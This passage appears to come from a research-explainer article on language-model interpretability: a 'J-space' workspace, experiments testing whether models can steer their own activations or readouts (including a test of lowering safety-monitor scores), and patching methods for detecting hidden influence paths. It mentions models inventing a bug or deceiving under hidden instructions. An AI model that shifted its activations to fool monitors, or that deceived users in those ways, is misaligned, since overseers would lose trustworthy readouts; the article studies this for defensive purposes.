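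Doing two things at once caused interference when one of them was arithmetic. The answer to the sum came near the top of the lens in 95 per cent of trials when the sum was the only extra task, but in 72 per cent when the model also had to concentrate on a concept. The concept and the answer also tended to appear at different tokens, whereas two concepts shared tokens about as often as expected by chance.

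The J-space can also help the model avoid saying something. In one test, the model read about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then had to name a country *other* than the one described. Removing the "France" vector from the earlier part of the J-space's range made the model about five times as likely to say "France" by mistake, but hardly affected its ability to name France when asked where the trip was. Removing another country's vector with equal strength increased mistakes much less. So an early representation of "France" seems to help prevent the answer that the description would otherwise prompt, which is a form of top-down control, though over a single word.

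### One format with many readers

If many parts of the network read the same representation, a single change to it should alter several results. Replacing "France" with "China" in the representation made the model give China's capital, language and continent. Gurnee and colleagues repeated this with countries, months, animals and number words, using 16 kinds of question. The swaps produced the matching answer in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and in 101 at double strength. At normal strength, country swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials and number-word swaps in none. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in a way that the lens's vectors don't match.

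The network's weights provide separate evidence. Each layer contains a block of artificial neurons that processes one position at a time. In the middle of the network, these blocks amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, but amplify the outputs of individual neurons no more strongly than random directions. Each direction was tested alone, so the amplification may differ when other information is present.

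Other components, called attention heads, carry information from one position to later ones. The researchers identified the 1 per cent of heads in the J-space's layers that copied J-lens vectors most strongly and faithfully, and switched them off. In the worst-affected layers, 67 per cent of the lens's top tokens stayed at the top, compared with 86 per cent when the researchers switched off random heads. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for the random heads. But when the researchers asked the model to report a concept they had added to its activations, switching off the selected heads reduced its success rate from 54 to 9 per cent. These heads matter much more for reporting the contents of the J-space than for ordinary prediction.

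### Comparison with the brain and limits of the lens

These results resemble what global workspace theory describes in the brain, where information becomes consciously accessible when a shared channel makes it available to many specialised processes. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory's best-known version, discuss the comparison with colleagues in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They call the finding a landmark in consciousness research because it provides a mechanistic version of their theory that researchers can test. They also note that the division appeared during training, although neither the network's design nor its training explicitly called for it. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

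Dehaene and Naccache had doubts about an early draft. In people, information enters the workspace abruptly, and they wanted evidence that this happened in the model too. Gurnee and colleagues then blended the input representations of two countries in varying proportions. In early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the blend. From about the depth where the J-space begins, they settled close to those for one country or the other. This measurement didn't use the lens, so the result also makes the boundary less likely to be an artefact of that method.

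Dehaene and Naccache also thought that 25 active vectors was a lot, since estimates of human working memory capacity are usually three or four items. Later tests showed that many of the vectors were variations on one theme. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time across all layers, and one or two in any single layer.

The theory also predicts workspace neurons with their own anatomy, but the J-space is spread over the same units that carry everything else. Deliberate and automatic processing in a language model therefore differ in their patterns of activity, and removing a set of neurons could not separate them. Another difference is that the brain sustains a thought through loops between regions, while a language model passes information through its layers once for each token. It can continue a line of reasoning for longer only by writing tokens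 and reading them back.

Gurnee and colleagues describe several limits of the lens. It can identify only concepts that fit in a single token, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears as two words. It lists concepts without showing how they relate, and some of its lists make no sense to a human reader. The noise in the early layers could mean that those layers contain nothing the model could report, or that the lens can't read them. How information enters the J-space is unknown. For anyone monitoring a model, the most serious limit is that harmful behaviour could become so well practised that it no longer goes through the J-space.

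Nearly all the experiments used Anthropic's own models, and Anthropic invited the commentators. According to the introduction to the commentary, Neel Nanda, who leads a language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic has also released code for the method and helped set up a public demonstration on open models, so other groups can check the rest. Gurnee and colleagues also cite an earlier study that fits the findings, in which Li and colleagues used the older logit lens to find the hidden step in a two-step question and changed the answer by altering that step.

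### A possible path of influence

Anything that writes to a format many circuits read can affect those circuits. If training rewarded a network for changing the output of some component, writing a misleading concept into the J-space might be an effective way to do it. The swaps show that such a change would have consequences. But the researchers made the swaps themselves, and the experiments don't show that one part of the model had learned to mislead another, or that training had rewarded it for doing so. The study therefore provides evidence of a causal path, but not of the reward and the response to training that leverage also requires.

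The J-space didn't affect the clearest automatic processes in the study. The model continued in Spanish and broke its lines in the right places whatever the researchers wrote to the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar test with instructions instead of swaps, showing the model JavaScript code and telling it to imagine that the code was Python. The token "python" rose sharply in the lens, but a probe that measured the programming language from activity outside the J-space hardly moved, although real Python code moved it a long way. The results were similar for verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters. An instruction could change the lens reading without changing the model's underlying representation of the text, which suggests some protection against this kind of influence. But training had given the model no particular reason to overcome that protection, so the test can't show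 how well it would hold up if training rewarded overcoming it.

Training can change behaviour through the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues took 10,000 unfinished tasks, interrupted each with a question such as what the most honest next step would be, and trained Haiku 4.5 only on the reflection that followed. They then tested it without asking it to reflect. In one test, the model had to summarise its progress after an earlier part of the transcript showed it inventing a software bug. Training lowered its average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the J-lens vectors for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but did not change the original model's score. In a second test, which gave the model hidden instructions to deceive a user, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing a similar set of vectors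 raised it only to 0.23.

The training had changed what the J-space contained during tasks where nobody had scored the model's actions, and those contents changed its actions. This still isn't leverage, because the training scored only the text of the reflections. The model was not rewarded for an honest summary, just as the delivery robot was not rewarded for wearing out its tyres. The researchers designed the training to produce this side effect, but the same mechanism could also produce effects that nobody wanted.

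## Whether language models can control their own activations

A readout is a score that a fixed formula computes from a network's activations, such as how far they point in a chosen direction. Because the formula is fixed, like the warehouse governor's rule, a model can change the score only by changing the activations. It can easily do this indirectly by writing different words, since it already controls its words. Shifting a readout while the words stay the same would be more surprising. Since 2025, three research groups have tested whether models can do this, and the later two designed their experiments to address weaknesses in earlier ones.

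### Sentences labelled by activations

In neurofeedback, people see a score based on their measured brain activity and try to change that score. For example, someone might look at pictures of spiders while trying to lower a score that reflects fear. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025), Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues adapted this method to language models with up to 70 billion parameters.

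They used short descriptions of moral and immoral behaviour. For each sentence, they averaged the model's activations over all the tokens to get *h̄*, then measured how far this average extended in a chosen direction *w*:

*a* = *w* · *h̄*.

The sentence's label was 1 if *a* was above the median for that direction, and 0 otherwise. They then showed the model up to 256 labeled sentences. They told it that the labels scored the activation of its "brain", but not which direction the labels were based on.

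One direction came from a probe that distinguished moral sentences from immoral ones. The others were principal components. The first principal component is the direction in which activations vary most from sentence to sentence, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation, and so on. Most of these components had no obvious meaning.

In the explicit task, the model had to write a new sentence that matched a requested label. In the implicit task, Ji-An and colleagues inserted a randomly chosen sentence as the model's reply, so the model's choice of words couldn't affect the result. They measured control with Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between the average of *a* when they requested label 1 and the average when they requested label 0, divided by the standard deviation. If the averages were 3 and 1 and the standard deviation was 4, *d* would be 0.5. They also repeated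 the tests with the labels swapped, in case the digits themselves had an effect.

The models succeeded at the explicit task and did better with more examples. Control was strongest for the morality direction and weaker for later principal components. A request aimed at one component moved that component more than the others on average up to about the 32nd component, but no longer did so by the 128th. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can control only a small part of their activations. The implicit task gave a similar pattern, but the effects were much smaller and were close to zero in the early layers.

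### Success without access to activations

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) objected that a model could succeed at the explicit task without any access to its activations. If the sentences labelled 1 are about helping people and those labelled 0 are about cheating, the model can continue the pattern by writing another sentence about helping. The new sentence will produce similar activations because it contains similar words.

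Aoki and colleagues argue that the implicit task may not avoid this problem, even though the model doesn't write the sentence. The model may still have planned a moral sentence, and traces of the plan could remain in its activations as it processes the inserted one. The experiments on rats paralysed with curare had the same weakness, because a rat that can't move can still issue commands to run.

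The objection may still apply to principal components, even though their labels are harder to guess from the words. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that simple probes predicted labels of this kind at least as well as the models did, using only the representation of the input before the first layer processes it. The test was about reporting labels, not controlling activations, but it suggests that even a direction with no obvious meaning can be partly predictable from the text.

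Aoki and colleagues therefore required the target to be a quantity to which the model has privileged access. People have privileged access to their own hunger because they can feel it, while everyone else has to infer it from what they say and do. A language model has privileged access to a quantity if someone who sees only the input and output text can't reliably work it out, but the model could in principle because its internal states encode it.

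To meet this requirement, they asked the model to write the same sentence on every turn and to get the highest score it could, without telling it what the score measured. The activations on a fixed sentence can still vary, because attention heads carry information to it from earlier in the conversation. After each reply, a probe estimated the probability *p* that the sentence was positive in tone, morally acceptable or true, depending on the test. Aoki and colleagues ran each 50-turn session under three scoring rules:

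- a score of 100*p*, rounded down
- 100 minus that score
- a random whole number from 0 to 100

A model that could control the readout should raise *p* under the first rule and lower it under the reversed one. In the sentiment test, the average *p* in the middle layer rose under all three rules, even when the scores were random. An experimenter who had used only the first rule might have mistaken the steady rise for control.

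Aoki and colleagues then compared the first rule with its reverse in 120 tests, covering four models, three kinds of sentence and five depths in the network. Half the tests used the probe, and half used the model's own answer to a question such as whether the sentence was positive. After correction for the number of tests, 45 showed a significant difference in the expected direction. Of these, 24 came from the sentiment sentences and only 8 from the true and false statements. All effects were small, with *d* or its equivalent below 0.5.

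They concluded that the models did not show reliable control. That seems right, but 45 significant results are too many to dismiss as chance, so the experiment is better evidence of a small, inconsistent effect than of no effect. Some of the sentiment results may have a simpler explanation. If *p* is 0.7, the model receives a score of 70 under the first rule and 30 under the reversed one. A run of high scores might make the whole conversation more positive in tone, which could raise the sentiment readout even if the model could not control it.

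The text also wasn't perfectly fixed, because the models wrote the sentence themselves and complied 93.7 per cent of the time on average. Aoki and colleagues point out that although success on their test would be evidence of control, a model that fails may still have the ability.

### Separating the writer from the subject

A month later, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, tried to determine how much each of three possible explanations contributed. A model might learn from the scores which sentences do well, as Aoki and colleagues suspected. It might choose sentences using information about its own activations. Or it might change how it processes a sentence, regardless of who wrote it. Only the last two would count as control.

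The main idea was to let one model write for another. On each turn, a writer produces a sentence, and the readout comes from a subject's activations as it processes that sentence. The writer sees the score and tries again. When the writer and subject are different models, the writer can't have inside information about the subject's activations. If such information helps, a model should do better on its own readouts than an equally skilled outsider.

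#### The 42 readouts

A sentiment readout would be a poor test of activation control, because a model could change it just by writing more cheerful text. Baldelli and colleagues included a few such readouts for comparison, but designed most of the 42 to be hard to guess from the text.

| Type of readout | Number | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Concept probes | 6 | Alignment with a direction for sentiment, morality or truthfulness |
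| Principal component bands | 12 | Alignment with a random direction among components ranked from 20 to about 3,000 |
| Encoder residuals | 12 | Alignment with a direction in the part of the activations that a separate model's summary of the sentence can't predict |
| Trajectory geometry | 12 | How sharply or abruptly the activations change from one token to the next |

For the first three types, the readout is an average over the *L* tokens of the sentence:

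(1/*L*) Σ cos(*h*ⱼ − *μ*, *v*),

where *h*ⱼ is the activation at token *j*, *μ* is the average activation over 20,000 ordinary sentences and *v* is the chosen direction. The cosine is 1 if the activation differs from the average in exactly that direction, and 0 if it differs at right angles to it. To choose directions for the principal component bands, Baldelli and colleagues drew 100 at random from each band and kept the two that were hardest to predict from simple features such as sentence length. They took most readouts at both a third and two-thirds of the way through the network.

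They then rescaled every readout so that ordinary sentences had a median of 50 and their 1st and 99th percentiles were 100 points apart. A change of 24 points is therefore about a quarter of the range that covers nearly all ordinary sentences.

#### Random scores and opposite instructions

Readouts can drift as a conversation gets longer, whatever the scores are. Baldelli and colleagues therefore matched every real session with at least one control session with the same instructions and opening sentence but random scores. If a readout rises by 8 points in the real session and 5 in the control, only the remaining 3 points could be due to the real feedback.

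Even those 3 points might not be control. Real scores tend to be similar from one turn to the next, while random ones jump about, and a steadier conversation might raise the readout by itself. This would look like success if the model had been told to raise the score. But it would also raise the score of a model told to lower it. Baldelli and colleagues therefore ran sessions with both instructions and calculated

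(real − random, when told to raise) − (real − random, when told to lower).

If steadiness adds 3 points under both instructions, the result is 0. If the readout rises by 4 points under the instruction to raise it and by 2 under the instruction to lower it, the result is 2. When the model writes freely, a positive result could still come from its choice of sentences, but using a fixed sentence rules that out.

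#### When models write freely

In the free-writing experiment, each of five models wrote for all five subjects, including itself. After 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own readouts by 24 points in the instructed direction, and Qwen3.5-27B had moved its own by 11. The other three models moved their own by no more than a point in either direction. But Gemma and Qwen moved the other models' readouts about as much as their own.

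A fair comparison has to allow for the fact that some models write better than others and some have readouts that move more easily. Baldelli and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the 20 pairs in which writer and subject were different:

effect ≈ *m* + *a*(writer) + *b*(subject),

where *m* is the average effect, *a* is the writer's skill relative to the average and *b* is how easily the subject's readouts move. Suppose *m* is 8 points, and a particular model has an *a* of 12 and a *b* of 2. Its predicted effect on itself is 22 points. If it achieved 30, the extra 8 would suggest that it had used information about its own activations to choose sentences. In the experiment, no model had an extra effect significantly above zero.

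The results also limit how much the models could have changed their processing of the sentences. When Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and OLMo-3.1-32B wrote the sentences, the readouts of Gemma and Qwen barely changed. Gemma and Qwen processed those sentences with the same instructions and scores in their context, so a strong ability to adjust their own processing should have changed their readouts there too. So at least part of the 24 points, and probably most of it, came from learning which sentences score well. This is striking because most of the readouts were supposed to be hard to guess. It also supports an objection that Aoki and colleagues had raised but not tested directly.

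#### When the sentence is fixed

Baldelli and colleagues then inserted the same sentence as the model's reply on each of 30 turns, so the text couldn't vary. They tested ten models with 40 sentences each. Seven models stayed within 0.2 points of zero on the comparison between raising and lowering. The other three showed small but statistically significant effects of 1.8 points (Qwen3.5-27B), 1.1 points (Qwen3.6-27B) and 0.4 points (Gemma-4-31B).

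These figures combine the effects of two instructions, so 1.8 points is an average of 0.9 in each direction. When Qwen3.5-27B wrote freely, it moved its readouts by 11 points in the instructed direction, about twelve times that average. Holding the words constant therefore removed nearly all of the effect.

The results are more convincing for the two Qwen models than for Gemma. The Qwen effects appeared within a few turns and persisted, whether or not the researchers had told the models how the readout was calculated. Gemma's effect became distinguishable from zero only in the last turns, and by the end it was visible only when the model had that explanation. In the Qwen models, most of the effect was two-thirds of the way through the network, and readouts a third of the way through barely moved.

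Baldelli and colleagues acknowledge that random scores might have different effects under the two instructions, and the comparison wouldn't cancel that difference. A human study could control for this with sham feedback, in which a participant sees scores recorded from someone else. Because the sentence is fixed and the model has no randomness, replaying a session's own scores would reproduce the session, and the choice of another sentence's scores would be arbitrary. They therefore trust only effects that are large, last over many turns and survive averaging across readouts. The Qwen results meet the last two criteria, but it is debatable whether an effect of less than 2 points is large. It is also unknown how the scores alter the activations.

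In tests with safety monitors, no model learned from feedback to lower a monitor's score as instructed, although one could raise it slightly.

### Thinking about aquariums

Models seem to control their activations much more easily when the instruction names a concept than when it provides only a score. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026, first released in 2025) asked Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". He measured how closely the activations on the copied sentence matched a vector for that word.

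In every model he tested, the match was closer on average when the model was told to think about the word than when it was told not to. Even in the second case, the match was usually closer than it was for unrelated words. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction.

Mentioning a word can bring it into a model's activations, as the tests of the J-space also found, but both of Lindsey's instructions mention the word, so this can't explain the difference between them. The model might instead be responding to any positive or negative phrase near the word. Lindsey tested this with prompts such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums", followed by the request to copy the sentence. These prompts produced a much smaller difference or none, so the models seem to respond to the instruction itself.

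Lindsey acknowledges that his test shares a weakness with the one by Ji-An and colleagues, since the activations might reflect a plan to write about the word. He tried to reduce this problem by telling the model to write nothing except the sentence. In the newer models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the match between the activations and the word faded to its ordinary level by the last layer, so the concept had almost no effect on what they wrote. In the older Claude 3 models, the match was still present in the last layer, as though the model were close to saying the word.

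The mechanism could be simple. Lindsey suggests that attention heads carry some trace of the word to later positions anyway, and that the instruction marks the word as deserving more or less attention. Models probably developed this ability for writing about a requested topic, and the instruction to "think about" something uses the same ability.

*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera et al., 2026) reports a similar test on 25 open-weight models with 4 billion to 744 billion parameters. All of them could strengthen a concept in their activations on request, and nearly all could adjust its strength when asked to think about it at an intensity from 1 to 4. Telling them not to think about the concept reduced it to roughly its level without any instruction, but generally no lower. No model could confine the change to a particular layer when asked.

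The effect was strongest at punctuation and words like "the". Kowalski and colleagues suggest that these tokens have spare capacity because the model needs to represent little else there. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) used a method that generates pictures from activations and found the same pattern in a model that handles both text and images. While the model copied sentences, the method successfully recovered the requested object 105 times, 97 of them at the word "the".

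These results are compatible with the much weaker effects of neurofeedback. A model told to think about aquariums can use its existing representation of that word, much as a person can raise their heart rate by imagining danger. With only a neurofeedback score, it would have to discover which internal change improves the score. Lindsey's test shows that words in a prompt can change a model's activations without changing its output, but the test doesn't require privileged access, because anyone who reads the prompt knows the target.

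### Small open models and feedback without training

The best test of whether models can control their activations from a score alone used open-weight models with 9 to 32 billion parameters, so larger or more capable models may behave differently. Ji-An and colleagues found that larger models generally had more control, but Kowalski and colleagues found no such relationship for named concepts. Of the 25 models in the second study, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest overall score, although it is smaller and much less capable than many of the others.

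A second limit is that the feedback appeared only in the conversation and never changed the model's weights. Animals that learn to control a single neuron usually practise for hours or days, long enough for the connections between their neurons to change. Ji-An and colleagues point out that their models had no equivalent process. An experiment of 20 or 30 turns may therefore greatly underestimate what a model could learn if training rewarded it for changing a readout.

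Ordinary training seems to improve control of named concepts, even though nobody trains for it. Kowalski and colleagues tested saved versions of two Olmo models from different stages of training. The models' overall score for control, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early in training to about 0.4 at the end. This ability is probably a by-product of learning to follow instructions and write about requested topics. It isn't leverage over a readout, because no readout affected the training.

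A closer match to the delivery planner would be a model whose training reward depended on one of the 42 readouts. Such a model might learn to shift the readout by much more than 2 points with the sentence fixed. But if it could also choose its words, it might well learn to change the sentence first, since two of the five models in the free-writing experiment found suitable sentences within 20 turns without any training.

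## How to detect and measure the influence

An engineer who suspects unintended influence has to find out whether a path exists outside the intended interface, whether it carries an effect, whether the effect is direct, and whether training shaped it. It makes sense to work in that order because the later tests take more work. The engineer can look for paths on a diagram before the system runs, but may have to retrain the system to find out what training did.

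### Looking for a path

Aerospace engineers have a method for finding sneak circuits, which are unplanned paths that trigger an unwanted function or block a wanted one even though every part works properly. Boeing's *Sneak Circuit Analysis Handbook* (1970), written for the Apollo programme, describes a launch vehicle with two cable connections that pull away as it leaves the ground. If they separate in the wrong order, current flows backwards through the coil that shuts down the engine, and the engine stops just after lift-off.

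To find such paths, an analyst redraws the circuit with only its power sources, switches, diodes, loads, connections and grounds. Every switch starts closed, so the drawing shows every route that current could take. A plug that separates in normal use counts as a switch, so the analyst has to consider what happens when it opens. The analyst then discards any route that needs an impossible combination of switch positions, such as one switch in two positions at once.

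The analyst next searches the simplified drawing for a few known patterns. The most troublesome looks like the letter H, with two lines from power to ground and a crossbar between them. Current can flow either way through the crossbar, depending on which switches are closed. NASA's *Sneak Circuit Analysis Guideline for Electromechanical Systems* (1995) attributes almost half of all critical sneak circuits to this pattern and mentions a list of more than 60 clues for checking it.

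In about two years, Boeing found over 60 sneak circuits in the Apollo spacecraft. The crew could avoid most of them by changing procedures. The work also exposed many errors in the drawings, which is one reason to use records of the system as built. But the method takes a lot of skilled labour, and NASA recommends it only where the potential hazard is high. According to *Sneak Path Analysis* (Gregory, 2017), safety engineers have not widely adopted the version that concentrates on unintended paths.

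ECSS's *Sneak analysis*, a European space-engineering memorandum, covers unexpected flows of mass, energy and data as well as electric current, so its method could apply to the warehouse draught. An analyst could draw the warehouse with every door open and trace where the air might go. The chilled sensor would fit one of Boeing's four categories, the sneak indication, in which a display misrepresents the system's condition. The analyst would find it only if the drawing included the building as well as the robot.

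Computer security has a stricter test. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced noninterference. SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, explains that one part of a system doesn't interfere with another if none of its actions can influence what the other part later sees. Let *s* be any sequence of inputs to the system, and let *s*′ be the same sequence with part A's inputs deleted. A doesn't interfere with B if

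output to B after *s* = output to B after *s*′

for every possible *s*.

This property is a relation between two runs, so no single run can reveal a violation. A log showing the governor allowing 2 metres per second could come from a robot with a cool motor or one with a chilled sensor. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* similarly points out that designers can't capture security properties by simply forbidding certain behaviours.

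The delivery robot would fail strict noninterference even without the draught, because the planner's driving is supposed to affect the governor through the motor. A later version, intransitive noninterference, permits influence through approved intermediaries. If the motor's temperature is the only approved intermediary, then two runs with the same motor temperatures must produce the same speed limits, whichever route the planner picks. This rule allows the effect of gentle driving but not that of the draught.

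For a small program, an engineer may be able to prove noninterference for every input. But the proof covers only what the model of the program includes. For example, one program can slow another by using a lot of processor time, and a model without timing would miss this. Nobody has a complete model of a warehouse, so there the definition is more useful for choosing which runs to compare.

### Activation patching and path patching

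A connection shown in a system diagram may have no effect. Almost every part of a neural network has some connection to later parts, so researchers usually measure effects by activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another.

*PatchLens* (2026) illustrates activation patching with two prompts. A researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", which normally produces "Rome". The researcher then repeats the second run but replaces one activation with the value saved from the first. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark. Repeating this for other layers and positions shows where the information is.

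The choice of prompts determines what the test can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, suggest pairing a prompt about the Colosseum with its Italian translation to find where the model stores the language. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" would instead locate the part of the model that determines which fact it recalls.

Copying an activation from a working run into a broken one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying one from a broken run into a working one tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results. Suppose a route passes two cold doors, and either draught alone keeps the sensor's average below 70 °C. When both doors are open, closing one doesn't change the speed limit, so neither draught looks necessary. When both are closed, opening either one raises the limit,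 so each draught is sufficient.

Patching a component normally changes everything that depends on it. Path patching changes only what travels along a chosen path. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, do this by giving each path its own copy of the input. Take a small invented network in which the first part doubles the input *x*, and the second part adds *x* to that result and squares the sum. The output is the second part's result plus the first part's result plus *x*:

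(2*x* + *x*)² + 2*x* + *x*.

With a separate label for each path, this becomes

(2*x*₃ + *x*₂)² + 2*x*₁ + *x*₀.

If every *x* is 1, the output is 12. Setting only *x*₃ to 0 lowers it to 4, so the path through both parts accounts for 8. Setting only *x*₁ to 0 lowers it to 10, so the path from the first part straight to the output accounts for 2. Ordinary patching of the first part would combine these into a single effect of 10.

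Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the method to test an existing explanation of how a small language model continues a phrase it has already seen. On their scale, 0 per cent meant the explanation did no better than treating the attention heads in question as irrelevant, and 100 per cent meant it matched the whole model's error on every example. The simplest version of the explanation scored 28.2 per cent, and adding more paths through the first layer raised this to 48.6 per cent. The original explanation identified real paths but left out much of what the model was doing.

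### Backup circuits

Removing a component can make it look unimportant if other components compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports this in language models, where knocking out one attention layer caused another to contribute more. Heimersheim and Nanda cite this compensation as restoring about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a component that adds 10 points to a score would lower the score by only 3.

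In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured how much the direction of copying activations matters in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. They gave the model text such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" and scored how strongly it preferred "Mary" to "John". Copying one head's activation from a normal run into a run with altered names raised the score by 2.575, while copying in the other direction lowered it by only 0.294.

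The two results differ because the head's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing:

removal effect = restoration effect + interaction

0.294 = 2.575 − 2.281.

One head ranked first among all 144 by its restoration effect but twelfth by its removal effect. An engineer needs both measurements, because restoration alone would miss the heads that detect a repeated name. Those heads had restoration effects close to zero, since they help only when later heads also have normal activations.

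Tests on single heads don't predict the effect of changing several at once. Replacing the activations of the 26 heads in the known circuit lowered the score by 4.75, but replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help when the circuit works, but push the model towards the wrong name when it doesn't.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether a backup really switches on in such cases. They argue that some components always oppose a signal, so removing the signal also removes the opposition. To test this, they varied the signal's strength λ from 1, its normal value, through 0, where it carries no information about the answer, to −1, where it favours the opposite answer. They found that another component's contribution *E* followed roughly a straight line:

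*E* = *c* + γλ.

Suppose *c* is 1 and γ is −3. The component then lowers the score by 2 when the signal is present and raises it by 1 when the signal is absent. A researcher who only deleted the signal would see the component's contribution rise by 3 and might conclude that a backup had started up, although the component followed the same rule throughout.

In four language models, 68 of the 81 components that the signal could reach had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Ahmad and colleagues chose the components for their connection to words about truth and falsity, and the main task was only to judge whether statements were true. The result may not explain every case of apparent repair, but it is a good reason to test several strengths instead of just deleting something. In the warehouse, the engineer could open the cold door a quarter of the way, then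 halfway, then fully. The governor has a threshold, so its response would probably jump instead of changing linearly.

### Unnatural activations

A patch can also put a network into a state that it would never reach by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows this with simple geometry. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Replacing the second coordinate of (1, 0) with that of (0, 1) combines two natural activations into (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin and therefore outside the disc.

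Such a state is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. But it might activate a pathway the network normally never uses, which could then produce the answer the researcher expected. An engineer who packed the robot's sensor in ice would run a similar risk. The cold might trigger a fault routine that lifts the speed limit, and the engineer would learn nothing about the draught.

One way to screen patches is to reject any that lie too far from natural activations. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, uses a statistical distance to flag suspicious patches. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested several such distances by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the ordinary test prompts. Switching them off showed which successful patches had depended on them.

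Distance from the nearest natural activation was a poor guide. It never scored above 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and it scored below 0.5 for every model on a task about gendered pronouns. The kind of distance that *reward-lens* uses gave inconsistent results across models and tasks.

A test further along the network worked better. Liu and Chen limited later neurons to the ranges those neurons had shown in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the patch's effect disappeared. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway drove individual neurons outside their usual ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. More elaborate versions of the test helped in most of those cases.

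Patches found by optimisation need particular care, because some methods search for the direction in the activations that most successfully changes the answer. When planted pathways drove neurons outside their usual ranges on the pronoun task, 81 to 100 per cent of the successes from one such search got most of their effect from those pathways. The search keeps whatever works, as the planner's training does, so a researcher looking for unintended influence can create a smaller version of the same problem.

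The evidence from unmodified models is more reassuring. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful patches relied on individual neurons outside their usual ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent of successes on a grammar task relied on such neurons when the search excluded the most likely directions. These figures don't rule out pathways that use unusual combinations of neurons.

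### Measuring the draught

For the delivery robot, a shield can serve the same purpose as a patch. Suppose the engineer takes over the choice of route and sends the robot on 50 direct runs and 50 detours in random order, with the same load and starting motor temperature each time. The governor "trips" if it imposes the lower speed limit at any point in a run. The engineer then repeats the test with a sleeve that shields the sensor, but not the motor, from the draught.

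| Sensor | Trips on the direct route | Trips on the detour | Change in trip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | −0.80 |
| Shielded | 45 of 50 | 46 of 50 | +0.02 |

With the sensor exposed, taking the detour lowers the trip rate from 0.90 to 0.10. With the sensor shielded, it raises the rate from 0.90 to 0.92. The effect of the draught on the sensor is therefore

−0.80 − 0.02 = −0.82.

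The shield did not change the count on the direct route, so there is no sign that it changed how the sensor responds to the motor. If the runs are independent, the 95 per cent interval for the draught's effect is about −0.98 to −0.66, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The interval for the remaining +0.02 is about −0.09 to +0.13, so a small effect by another path, such as the draught cooling the motor itself, is still possible.

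The −0.82, like a relative gain, applies only near the conditions of the test. On a quiet shift, the governor might never trip on either route, and the same draught would appear to have no effect.

### Direct or indirect

The planner could be influencing the governor more directly than through the robot's movements. To check, the engineer can park the robot, hold its motor at a fixed temperature, disconnect the wheels, and let the planner issue commands for each route. If the speed limit changes with the commands, the planner must be influencing the governor some other way, perhaps through shared memory. The fixed sentences in the neurofeedback experiments had a similar purpose.

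The engineer can also replace the planner with a simple program that drives the same detour at the same speeds. If the governor again trips in about 5 of 50 runs, the movements are enough to explain the effect. If it trips in 20 of them, the planner is probably doing something that the program doesn't reproduce, such as pausing briefly at the cold door.

Inside a neural network, two arrangements can look the same under ordinary patching. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B reads A and strengthens or cancels its effect. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching to tell them apart, because only the second has a direct connection from A to the output.

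### Whether training shaped it

This test requires retraining, because a planner with fixed weights would keep taking the detour even with the sensor shielded. Kenton and colleagues illustrate the difference with a mouse that can go left or right across ice to find cheese. The mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it goes right, and 0.30 if it goes left. If someone starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, a mouse that can learn from repeated trials should switch sides, but it will still go right if the cheese is moved only once, after it has learned.

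The equivalent test for the robot is to retrain the planner with the shield in place and a second copy for just as long without it. If the first returns to the direct route while the second stays on the detour, then the path's benefit sustained the detour. To find out whether the planner also needed that benefit to learn the detour, the engineer would have to train new planners from scratch with the shield on.

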